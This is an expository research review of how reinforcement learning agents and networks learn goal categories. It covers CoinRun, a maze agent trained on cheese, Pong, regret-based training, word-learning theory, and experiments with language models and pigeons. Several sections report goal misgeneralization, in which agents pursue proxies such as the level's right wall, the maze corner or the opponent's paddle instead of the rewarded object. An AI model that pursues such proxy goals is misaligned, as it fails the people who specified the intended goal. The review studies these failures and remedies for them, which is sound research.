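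Early training can also have lasting effects by leaving the network less able to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that training an agent too heavily on its first few experiences can impair all its later learning. The agent went on to collect data that were good enough to learn from, but it could not make use of them. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have since shifted their focus from early overfitting to causes they can measure, such as neurons that no longer respond to any input and weights that grow too large.

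Some loss of this kind may contribute to value inhibition, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Brown and Young's agents generally recovered their reward soon after the goal changed. Inhibition was also specific to goals that shared a feature, whereas a network that had become generally worse at learning should have had trouble with unrelated goals too.

Brown and Young ultimately want to know how successive stages of training shape large AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, offer some evidence that early stages have lasting effects in those systems too. They pretrained language models on text that differed in how it discussed AI, then gave all the models the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Models pretrained on more positive discussion of AI remained better aligned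 than the baseline models. This resembles value persistence, but nobody has described a language model's goals with a short list of features, so the equations can't yet be applied to language models.

Even within mazes, the evidence comes from one network architecture, one training algorithm and training histories of at most two stages. Brown and Young argue that the many combinations of colors and shapes partly make up for having a single seed, since chance effects should average out over similar histories. This supports claims about general patterns, such as persistence, much more than claims about one particular agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond. Brown and Young also mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and of earlier goals.

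The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. An agent that pursued red crosses and blue rings, but neither blue crosses nor red rings, would break this rule, because the two pairs contain the same four features and so must have the same total value. Real agents seem to break it to some extent. Scoring each object separately for each agent gives a loss of 0.0921, compared with 0.1247 for the best possible sum of features. Adding terms for pairs of features also improved the version of the model without effects between features. Psychologists have similarly disputed whether animals learn about the parts of a compound signal or the compound as a whole.

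The prediction also requires an estimate of the saliency matrix. Brown and Young estimated it from the choices of agents trained in these mazes, and they tested it on held-out training histories but never on held-out features. To predict what an agent would do after training on a yellow star, one would first have to train some agents on yellow things and on stars, or find a way to measure salience in advance, as Hermann and Lampinen did for color, shape and texture in untrained networks.

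## Object or place: the coin, the cheese and the Pong paddle

Brown and Young describe every object by its color and shape, which suits mazes where the goal can appear on any empty square. If a rewarded object is always in the same place, an agent can earn the full reward by learning the place and ignoring the object. An agent can also follow a different object that happens to move in step with the rewarded one. A list of the rewarded object's own properties would include neither the place nor the other object.

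### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels, in which a character starts at the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. When they moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. Recordings from a later replication, collected as *coinrun videos*, show the same behavior, with episodes lasting until time runs out and the agent scoring zero.

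An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be sampling error, but Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may account for it, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

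Langosco and colleagues allowed for skill by using as their baseline the rate at which an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it anyway. Their agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them. The two groups scored the levels differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

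When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often in the test, and raising that share reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues scattered the coin over the rightmost 20% of every training level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere. Running straight to the wall would have missed the coin in many of those levels, so the rewards fitted the goal of getting the coin better than the goal of reaching the wall.

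Armstrong and colleagues also tried a method that uses no rewards from levels with moved coins. Their agent explored 50 such levels, and an algorithm compared the scenes from those levels with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After more training on the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, while an agent trained on the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper gives little detail of how it forms the candidates, so other researchers would find it hard to check the result.

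### A direction or a wall

An agent that goes to the end of the level may have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which it had learned by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

The training method also uses a critic, a part of the agent that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate was highest just before it did so. The critic and the policy share a convolutional network and learned from the same rewards, but the critic responded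 to the wall while the policy kept moving right. Someone who looked only at the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

The rival can also be an object the agent needs to earn its reward. In another maze game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The category it had learned, whatever it was, included these pictures of keys, which could not be picked up.

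### Inside an agent trained on cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a square region around that corner, and varied the size of the region. Larger regions helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The mazes needed much more variety than CoinRun, where a little had been enough.

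In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these agents, trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 block of squares nearest the corner. Its mazes measure up to 25 by 25 squares, and its network has 3.5 million weights. The researchers ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese lay outside the training region, and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what the researchers call the decision square.

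The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "it goes to the corner" is a poor summary of its behavior. In some mazes, it went to neither place. To see whether its choices followed a pattern, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. They used three:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
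- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%, so using the three distances eliminated more than a third of the errors that guess would make. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. Distance from the corner mattered most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9%.

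The third distance, the straight-line distance to the cheese, is the most surprising, because an agent that planned its route well would act on the number of steps and not on how close the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it. The evidence for this distance is weaker than for the other two. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its effect had the expected direction in nine of thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, compared with all thirteen for the other two distances.

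### Eleven channels and one edited number

About halfway through the network, the maze image has become 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 in which the positive numbers marked the position of the cheese.

A channel could track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers tested the effect by replacing the numbers in the 11 channels with numbers the network had produced for a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

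The researchers then changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. They chose a square in the maze, found the matching position in one of the 11 channels, and set the number there to +5.5. Without any retraining, the agent often headed for the chosen area and ignored the real cheese.

The edit had less effect the farther the chosen square was from the route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues calculated the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the shortest path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, it was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. If every step had these probabilities, the agent's chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move would be about 1.3% with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also help the agent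 find cheese.

A different kind of edit changed the agent's attraction to the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference as the agent ran, the agent usually behaved as though the cheese were hidden. They made a second pattern by comparing the original maze with one whose path reached farther into the top right corner. Adding this pattern drew the agent more strongly to the corner. Each edit worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese pattern, for example, did not make the agent pursue cheese more. Combining the two successful edits produced both effects.

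Both the cheese and the corner attracted this agent, and which one prevailed depended on the layout of the maze. The agent had therefore not learned a single category. An experimenter who always put the cheese near the corner would conclude that the agent had learned the intended goal, while one who always put it far away might conclude that it had not. The farm table in the first section gives each object a "yes" or "no", but for this agent the answer for a piece of cheese would depend on its location.

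Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context. Their statistics would also fit a single fixed preference that values both the cheese and the corner and discounts each by its distance. The two descriptions lead to similar predictions about where the agent goes, and the edits don't show which is right, since a single preference could have separate parts for cheese and corner.

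### The paddle that follows the ball

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. The computer opponent follows the ball's height with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

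The researchers discovered this by building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents use concept bottlenecks, layers that force a network to express its input in terms people understand before using it to decide anything. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions, and the second calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations by reinforcement learning. The researchers then convert that network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

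The researchers traced one of the Pong agent's decisions through its decision tree and found a test of the vertical distance between the two paddles. They inferred that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball, although other tests on the same path used the distance to the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

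They then made the opponent's paddle invisible, but it kept playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks trained on the same game fell to about the level of random play. Before this test, the deep networks had seemed to be using sensible information. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles. Such a map can show that an object matters to the network, but not what the network uses it for.

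Hiding the paddle is an imperfect cue-conflict test. It removes an object that was on screen throughout training, so an agent might fail simply because the picture looks unfamiliar. Random play also looks more like lost competence than skilled pursuit of a wrong goal, so it fits the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which is a fairer test because both cues remain visible but no longer match. They cite results from both versions as evidence that the importance maps were misleading.

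The readable layer also made the problem easy to fix. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. It could then play with the opponent visible or hidden, and its average score in the ordinary game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents that received the full list. This approach requires someone to read the tree and recognize a bad cue, and it depends on a suitable list of objects. In these experiments, the list came almost without error from the game's memory. With simulated detection errors, similar agents learned about as well in all but one of the games tested.

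### Training where regret is greatest

Another remedy is to find levels that expose a wrong goal and train on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by measuring regret, the best score any policy could achieve in a level minus the agent's expected score. Suppose cheese is worth one point and an agent always goes to the corner.

| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
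| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese in a side passage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that looks for the highest regret chooses the second level. One that looked for the agent's lowest scores might choose the third, where there is nothing to learn because no agent could do better. If levels like the second are rare, ordinary training may not correct the agent, as with the rare fields of plastic wheat in the first section. Once the adversary selects these levels, the agent's regret is 1, and it can reduce that regret only by learning to go to the cheese.

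Training aims to make the policy's highest regret across levels as low as possible, which is known as minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum has an expected score within ε of the best possible for any mix of levels. The basic theorem assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, so some policy could act optimally in every level and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore on average over any mix of levels.

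The adversary still has to be able to choose the unusual levels, and those levels need correct rewards. On the farm, someone would have to add plastic wheat to the possible objects and decide whether it earns a point. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels. If the agent sees only part of each level, the guarantee has to allow for regret that no policy could avoid.

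The experiments used three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the substitute goal can reduce the agent's reward, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also tried training without any of these levels and training only on them.

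In the corner task and in keys and chests, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish task, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

The regret-based methods needed fewer such levels. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. Another also makes random edits to the stored levels. In the corner task, every version of these methods led to the intended behavior when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the editing method had the exact regret for each level, it succeeded in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

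An agent trained with a weaker method or fewer distinguishing levels could learn the goal for only some positions of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 places, and the agents succeeded in more of these places as the method improved or the share of distinguishing levels rose. Such an agent, like the network that Mini and colleagues studied, may appear to have learned the right or the wrong goal depending on where the experimenter puts the cheese.

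When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the replay method had none to find. The editing method couldn't create any because, in the main experiments, the researchers allowed only edits that preserved the type of level. When they also allowed edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, the editing method could prevent the wrong goal even if the original mix had no distinguishing levels.

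Estimating regret was harder. Calculating it exactly requires the best possible score, which the researchers found by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. A more practical method used the best score the agent had ever achieved in that level. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and still averages one. Its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the estimate gives the adversary no reason to choose that level. This error is likely in levels with many keys and few chests, where an agent seldom gets a high score by chance. In keys and chests, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

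## Dalmatians, dogs or animals: how general a category is learned

An agent that finds the cheese anywhere in a maze may still have learned a category narrower or broader than cheese. If every piece in training was cheddar, the rewards fit cheddar, cheese and food equally well, and moving the cheese doesn't show which one the agent learned. People learning words have the same problem, because a single creature can be a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal. Psychologists call these levels subordinate, basic and superordinate. People learn basic-level names fastest and use them most.

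Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a learner who sees a Dalmatian and hears someone call it a "fep". The learner might reasonably guess that all dogs are feps. But if the next few feps are also Dalmatians, the word begins to look like a name for Dalmatians only. The examples still fit "dog" and "animal", but seeing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant dog and someone had picked the examples at random from all dogs.

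Two older kinds of theory have trouble explaining this change of mind. In one, learners rule out any meaning that an example contradicts, but more Dalmatians rule out neither "dog" nor "Dalmatian". In the other, learners track how often a feature accompanies the word, but the features of dogs and of Dalmatians have both accompanied "fep" every time. The one-unit network on the farm would likewise give "dog" and "Dalmatian" equal credit if both inputs were equally strong.

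### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation starts from how the examples came about. Suppose that "fep" covers K objects and that each example is a random draw from them. The probability of drawing any particular object is 1/K, and the probability of a particular series of n draws is 1/K multiplied by itself n times. For a candidate category h that contains all the examples X, this gives

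p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

A category that leaves out any of the examples gets a probability of zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this formula the size principle. A smaller category makes the examples it contains more probable than a larger one does, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Bayes' rule combines this probability with the prior, p(h), which is how plausible the learner found the category before seeing any examples:

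p(h | X) = p(X | h) · p(h) / (sum of the same product over all candidate categories)

Suppose a world has 100 animals, of which 30 are dogs and 10 of those dogs are Dalmatians, and a learner initially finds the three categories equally plausible. The probability that the first example is a particular Dalmatian is 1/10 if the category is Dalmatians, 1/30 if it is dogs and 1/100 if it is animals. These add up to 0.143, so after seeing that example the learner gives "Dalmatians" a probability of 0.1 / 0.143 = 0.70.

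| Dalmatians seen | Belief in "Dalmatians" | Belief in "dogs" | Belief in "animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

Each further Dalmatian triples the odds of "Dalmatians" against "dogs", because there are three times as many dogs as Dalmatians. To judge whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the categories that contain poodles. The total is 0.30 after one example and 0.04 after three.

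The prior can explain why people often extend a word to other breeds after a single example. If the learner initially considers "dogs" four times as plausible as either alternative, the probability that the word covers a poodle is 0.59 after one Dalmatian and 0.13 after three. More varied examples favor a broader category. Three dogs of different breeds rule out "Dalmatians" and, with equal priors, leave the probability of "dogs" at 0.97.

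The prior also has to exclude most of the possible categories. A hundred animals form 2¹⁰⁰ sets, and if the learner gave them all equal weight, the size principle would always favor the set containing only the examples. On the farm, the agent's category would cover only the plants it had already touched. Xu and Tenenbaum avoid this by allowing only the categories in a tree, which they built from people's ratings of how similar the objects were. Their theory takes the levels of the tree as given and explains only how learners choose among them.

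### A teacher's examples and an agent's finds

The size principle assumes that somebody drew the examples from the category. *Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which learners narrowed a word's meaning only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples.

Three Dalmatians don't favor the smallest category, however, if the agent found them itself. Suppose it wanders through a park touching whatever animals it meets, and scores a point for each of the first three, all Dalmatians. They may all have been Dalmatians because the park has a lot of them, since the scoring rule determined only whether each animal earned a point. "Dalmatians", "dogs" and "animals" all predict those three points with a likelihood of 1, whatever the size of the category, so a Bayesian learner that started with equal beliefs in the three would still have equal beliefs.

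The agent's own habits can also be why all its rewarded examples are Dalmatians. Once rewards have made it more likely to approach Dalmatians, it will touch more of them and fewer poodles, and a thousand rewarded Dalmatians in a row would be no evidence about whether poodles are rewarded. But the agent can come across objects that earn nothing, and word learners often don't get such negative examples. One poodle that earns nothing rules out both "dogs" and "animals", and one that earns a point rules out "Dalmatians".

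Marty and colleagues count only the bits needed to state a rule and correct its mistakes, so the size of the category doesn't matter among rules that make no mistakes. If they also counted the bits needed to specify which feps the teacher had drawn, each fep would take log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits under "Dalmatians" and log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits under "dogs", and the size principle would apply again.

The policy gradient from the first section has no term for how an object came to be in front of the agent. If a designer stocked the park only with Dalmatians to indicate that only Dalmatians count, the training rule would not account for the reason behind that choice. The agent might still learn a narrow category, but it would do so because of its inductive biases.

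### How robust the effect is in people

Xu and Tenenbaum found the predicted narrowing in both adults and children. In 2011, the psychologists Spencer, Perone, Smith and Samuelson proposed a different explanation. They argued that people who see three Dalmatians side by side compare them, which makes the details the dogs share easier to remember. When they showed the examples one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and people extended the word to other dogs more often after three Dalmatians than after one.

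Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments of 50 adults each to find out which details of the procedure mattered. Participants helped a character called Mr. Frog, who speaks another language, by clicking on all the "wugs" among 24 pictures of vegetables, vehicles and animals. The experiments varied whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, whether trials with one example came before or after those with three, and two other details.

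Only the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. In Lewis and Frank's six experiments that began with single examples, the narrowing was large, ranging from 1.10 to 1.43 standard deviations. Three of these experiments showed the examples one at a time. In the six that began with three examples, the narrowing ranged from 0.02 to −0.43, where a negative number means a reversal. Participants who had already seen three green peppers chose narrowly even when a later trial showed only one. Lewis and Frank suggest that these participants still had the earlier peppers in mind.

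The order of the trials mattered even when the later trial used a new word. A learner who applied the size principle to each word separately would have counted only one example of the new word. The participants seem to have treated the earlier trials as a guide to what Mr. Frog wanted, so this simple calculation doesn't fully describe what people do.

Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson (2016), in *The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization*, had already built a model that reproduced both the original effect and the reversal. In the model, the memory of a breed fades faster than the memory of a broader kind, and repeated pairings of a word and a feature count for less than new ones. Three Dalmatians shown in sequence therefore strengthen the link between the word and the breed less than three shown together, and the link starts to fade before the last one appears. But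 the model simulates learners with one example and those with three separately, so it cannot represent the order of trials. In Lewis and Frank's data, showing the examples one at a time did not weaken the effect when trials with a single example came first.

### Similarity to the examples

A simpler theory is that people extend a word to anything that looks enough like the examples. Vera (2026) tested this in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, using Lewis and Frank's data from 520 people, some of whom took part more than once. Vera encoded the pictures in ten ways, using eight trained image networks, a network with random weights and the raw pixels. For each trial, Vera averaged the examples' encodings and measured how far each test picture's encoding was from that average.

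Within the domain of the examples, such as animals, people chose a picture less often the farther it was from the average. This held when distance was measured with any of the eight trained networks, or even with the untrained one, but not with raw pixels. But when Vera allowed the effect of distance to vary from picture to picture, it remained clear for only five of the eight trained networks.

Distance also did not explain how people responded to different sets of examples. The table shows how often they chose other members of the broad category, such as a turtle or a horse, alongside distances from one of the trained networks. The rows give animal examples, but the figures also include vegetables and vehicles.

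| Examples of the word | Broad matches chosen | Average distance to the examples |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 2.6% | 0.880 |
| Three Dalmatians | 1.1% | 0.892 |
| Three breeds of dog | 1.8% | 0.861 |
| Three kinds of animal | 77.5% | 0.845 |

The distances differ by only about 5%, yet people were some seventy times more likely to choose a broad match after seeing three kinds of animal than after seeing three Dalmatians. After broad examples, they still chose only 0.34% of the pictures from other domains, so they had not simply become more lenient. For example, they chose a photograph of a turtle in 431 of 600 sessions for a word taught with three kinds of animal, but in only one of those sessions for a word taught with three kinds of vehicle.

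This jump is only weak evidence for the size principle. Examples of three kinds of animal contradict the meaning "dogs", so a learner who only ruled out contradicted meanings would also move on to "animals". The size principle could help explain why people stopped at "animals", since "things" would also fit the examples.

The average of the examples also doesn't show how varied they are. Vera tried another rule, which accepts a picture if it is at least as typical as the least typical example, so more varied examples make it more lenient. With one of the trained networks, this rule accepted none of the 12 broad matches after narrow examples and 10 of them after broad ones, without accepting any of the 48 pictures from other domains. These rates are close to people's. But the same network rejected the turtle, and after three breeds of dog or their equivalents it accepted 3 of the 12 broad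 matches, far more than people did. A second network also accepted 10 of the 12 after broad examples, but it accepted 20 of the 48 pictures from other domains too.

Visual similarity may therefore explain more of people's behavior than distance to the average does, if the learner takes the spread of the examples into account. Even with distance to the average, the best single cutoff for the most favorable network produced a rise of 67 percentage points from narrow to broad examples, compared with 76 for people, a difference of about one picture out of 12. For the least favorable network, the rise was 8 points.

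Vera, the study's only author, fixed the analysis plans internally but did not register them publicly. The comparison of networks and people on the same pictures was exploratory, and Vera designed it after seeing how people had responded. The figures of 1.1% and 77.5% are more secure, because they are simple averages of Lewis and Frank's public data and don't depend on any network.

### Labels and the level a network starts from

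Many image networks learn from ImageNet, whose labels distinguish breeds of dog but never group them as "dog". Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, compared a network trained on the usual 1,000 labels with one of the same design trained on 308 basic-level labels. Dogs formed several clusters in the first network's encodings but a single tight cluster in the second's. The second network also separated natural things from artificial ones, although none of its labels marked that distinction.

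Peterson and colleagues compared both networks with people's ratings of how similar 120 images were. The network trained on basic-level labels accounted for 57% of the variation in the ratings, and the standard one for 38%. Training on the narrow labels first and the basic ones later also gave 57%, but the opposite order gave only 41%. Basic-level labels are not essential for a good match, since in earlier work a different network trained only on narrow labels had matched people's ratings about as well.

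They then gave the networks a version of the "fep" task. How strongly a network extended the word to a picture was proportional to e^(−n·d), where d is the picture's distance from the average of the examples and n is the number of examples. If a poodle is one unit farther from that average than another Dalmatian is, the network extends the word to the poodle e^(−1) = 0.37 times as strongly as to that Dalmatian after one example, and e^(−3) = 0.05 times as strongly after three.

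The standard network hardly extended the word beyond the breed, even after one example. All the networks that had learned basic-level labels extended it further, as people do. The narrowing with more examples is not evidence about the networks, because Peterson and colleagues built it into the formula through n. The training labels changed how broadly a network extended the word after one example. An agent that starts from a network trained on breeds might likewise form a narrower category from its first rewarded Dalmatian than an agent whose network learned the label "dog".

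### Why broad distinctions come first

Networks also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explain this with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict the item's properties, such as flying. The network has two layers of weights and uses only multiplication and addition.

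What such a network learns depends on patterns in the table of items and properties. Each pattern is a distinction between items, together with the properties that go with it. The pattern's strength, called its singular value, measures how much of the table it accounts for. Suppose the items are a Dalmatian, a poodle, a Siamese cat and a Persian cat. All four have fur, the dogs bark, the cats meow, and each breed has one property of its own, such as spots. The pattern common to all four has a singular value of √7 ≈ 2.65. The distinction between dogs and cats has a value of √3 ≈ 1.73, and the distinctions between the two dogs and between the two cats have a value of 1 each. The broader distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and properties that occur together.

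If s is a pattern's singular value and ε its small strength at the start of training, the time the network takes to learn it is about

t = (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the overall speed. With ε at 0.01, the network learns to tell dogs from cats in 2.98τ and to tell the breeds apart in 4.61τ. The order comes from having two layers. Each layer's weights change in proportion to the strength of the other layer, so a strong pattern speeds up its own learning. With a single layer, the division by s disappears from the formula and the times are 5.15τ and 4.61τ, so the broad distinction has no head start.

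The order of learning affects how far the network extends a new fact. Suppose it learns that the Dalmatian has some new property, and training changes only the weights that lead to that property. Saxe and colleagues show that the network then predicts the property for other items in proportion to how similar their internal encodings are to the Dalmatian's. In the example, if the prediction for the Dalmatian is 1, the predictions for the others depend on how much the network already knew:

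| What the network has learned | Prediction for the poodle | Prediction for each cat |
|---|---|---|
| Only what all four share | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also dogs against cats | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Also the breeds | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The network extends a single new fact about a Dalmatian to all the animals early in training, to dogs a little later, and mainly to Dalmatians at the end. Children's inferences also tend to become more specific with age. The category narrows because the network has learned more about animals in general, rather than because it has seen more examples of the category, as in the size principle. If a reward worked the same way as the new fact, an agent's category would depend on how finely its network already distinguished the objects when the rewards began.

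Some categories are too weak for the network to learn. Saxe and colleagues analyze groups of items that tend to share a set of properties, hidden among many unrelated items and properties. At one level of noise, with 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the network can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 properties. By their formula, it would fail to learn a category of 30 items that share 30 properties.

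The theory predicts that the broadest distinction always has the advantage in an ordinary hierarchy, which seems to conflict with the special status of the basic level in people. Saxe and colleagues show that the middle level can have the advantage instead if its categories are very unlike one another, as they would be if dogs and birds had almost nothing in common. They also note that the evidence for the basic level usually comes from naming tasks with older children or adults, while the evidence that broad distinctions come first includes infants who cannot yet speak. The two findings may therefore describe different stages of development and different tasks.

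### Language models and the broader category

Language models have learned about categories at every level from text. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use this knowledge as people do. The task is to judge whether a computer program that produced certain whole numbers up to 100 would also produce another. For example, 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd, but they also all end in 3. There are 50 odd numbers in the range and 10 that end in 3, so the size principle favors the narrower rule by a factor of 5⁴ = 625. People also strongly favored the narrower rule.

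When asked directly, the five language models showed little sign of this preference, either with numbers or in a similar game with cities. Llama-3-8B, for example, answered yes to 85% of the questions about numbers, compared with 24% for people. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, almost always correctly identified which numbers had which properties. When the prompt listed each number's properties, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's. Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect on it, but the smaller models benefited less consistently.

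The list of properties gives the model a set of candidate categories, much as Xu and Tenenbaum gave one to their Bayesian learner, whereas people managed without a list. All five models are now several generations old. Step-by-step reasoning helped, which is a reason to expect better results from newer models that reason before they answer.

A model can also draw on knowledge from text to recognize a broad category that was never named in its training on images. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, joined an image network to a language model and trained only a small network that connected them. The combined model learned to answer questions about 1,216 narrow categories, such as whether a picture contained a crow. In the strictest version, none of the training questions included broader categories such as "bird".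 The model still recognized birds and other broad categories in new pictures more often than chance. When the researchers replaced the language model's learned weights with random ones, the combined model performed close to chance.

The model recognized broad categories only when the pictures in them resembled one another, and it did better on categories whose pictures were more alike. Xu and colleagues reassigned the pictures so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus. The language model still encoded both words as birds, but recognition of broad categories fell to chance, so the model was not simply applying a rule that crows are birds. Swapping pictures only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins, hardly changed performance.

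*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) tested how vision-language models generalize a property across a category, which is a different ability from recognizing the category's members. The models were told that bears had an unfamiliar property and then asked whether a particular bear had it. The two models that had passed preliminary tests extended the property most readily when the statement was about "all bears", less readily for "bears" and least for "some bears". Children and adults showed the same order in an earlier experiment. The wording showed the models how far to generalize, but a reward for touching one bear would not.

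## Looks or use: pigeons, people and robots that learn from outcomes

On the farm, wild blackberries and iron ore look nothing alike, but both are harvestable things. An agent can learn such a category from reward only if it can group objects that look different by the outcome they share. Psychologists have studied related questions in pigeons since the 1960s, using food as the reward.

### Pigeons that peck at pictures of people

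In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave hungry pigeons grain for pecking at photographs that contained people, but not for pecking at others. *Picture-object recognition in pigeons*, by Delius, Emmerton and colleagues, reports that the birds saw 80 slides in random order, half of them with people. After about 700 trials they pecked more often at the slides with people. When the researchers switched to 80 new slides, the birds immediately showed the same preference.

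Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, got similar results with trees, water and one particular woman. Some of the unrewarded slides showed things similar to the rewarded category, such as celery and a vine on a cement wall in the tree experiment, and snow and ice in the water experiment. On slides the birds had never seen, the estimated chance that a bird would peck faster at a rewarded slide than at an unrewarded one averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. For a bird that couldn't tell them apart, it would be 0.5.

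The birds could have done this without noticing the people. Delius and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Greene in which pigeons that seemed to recognize people relied mostly on something in the background. In 1987 Edwards and Honig removed that cue by pairing slides of the same scene with and without a person, and their pigeons learned to use the person as the cue.

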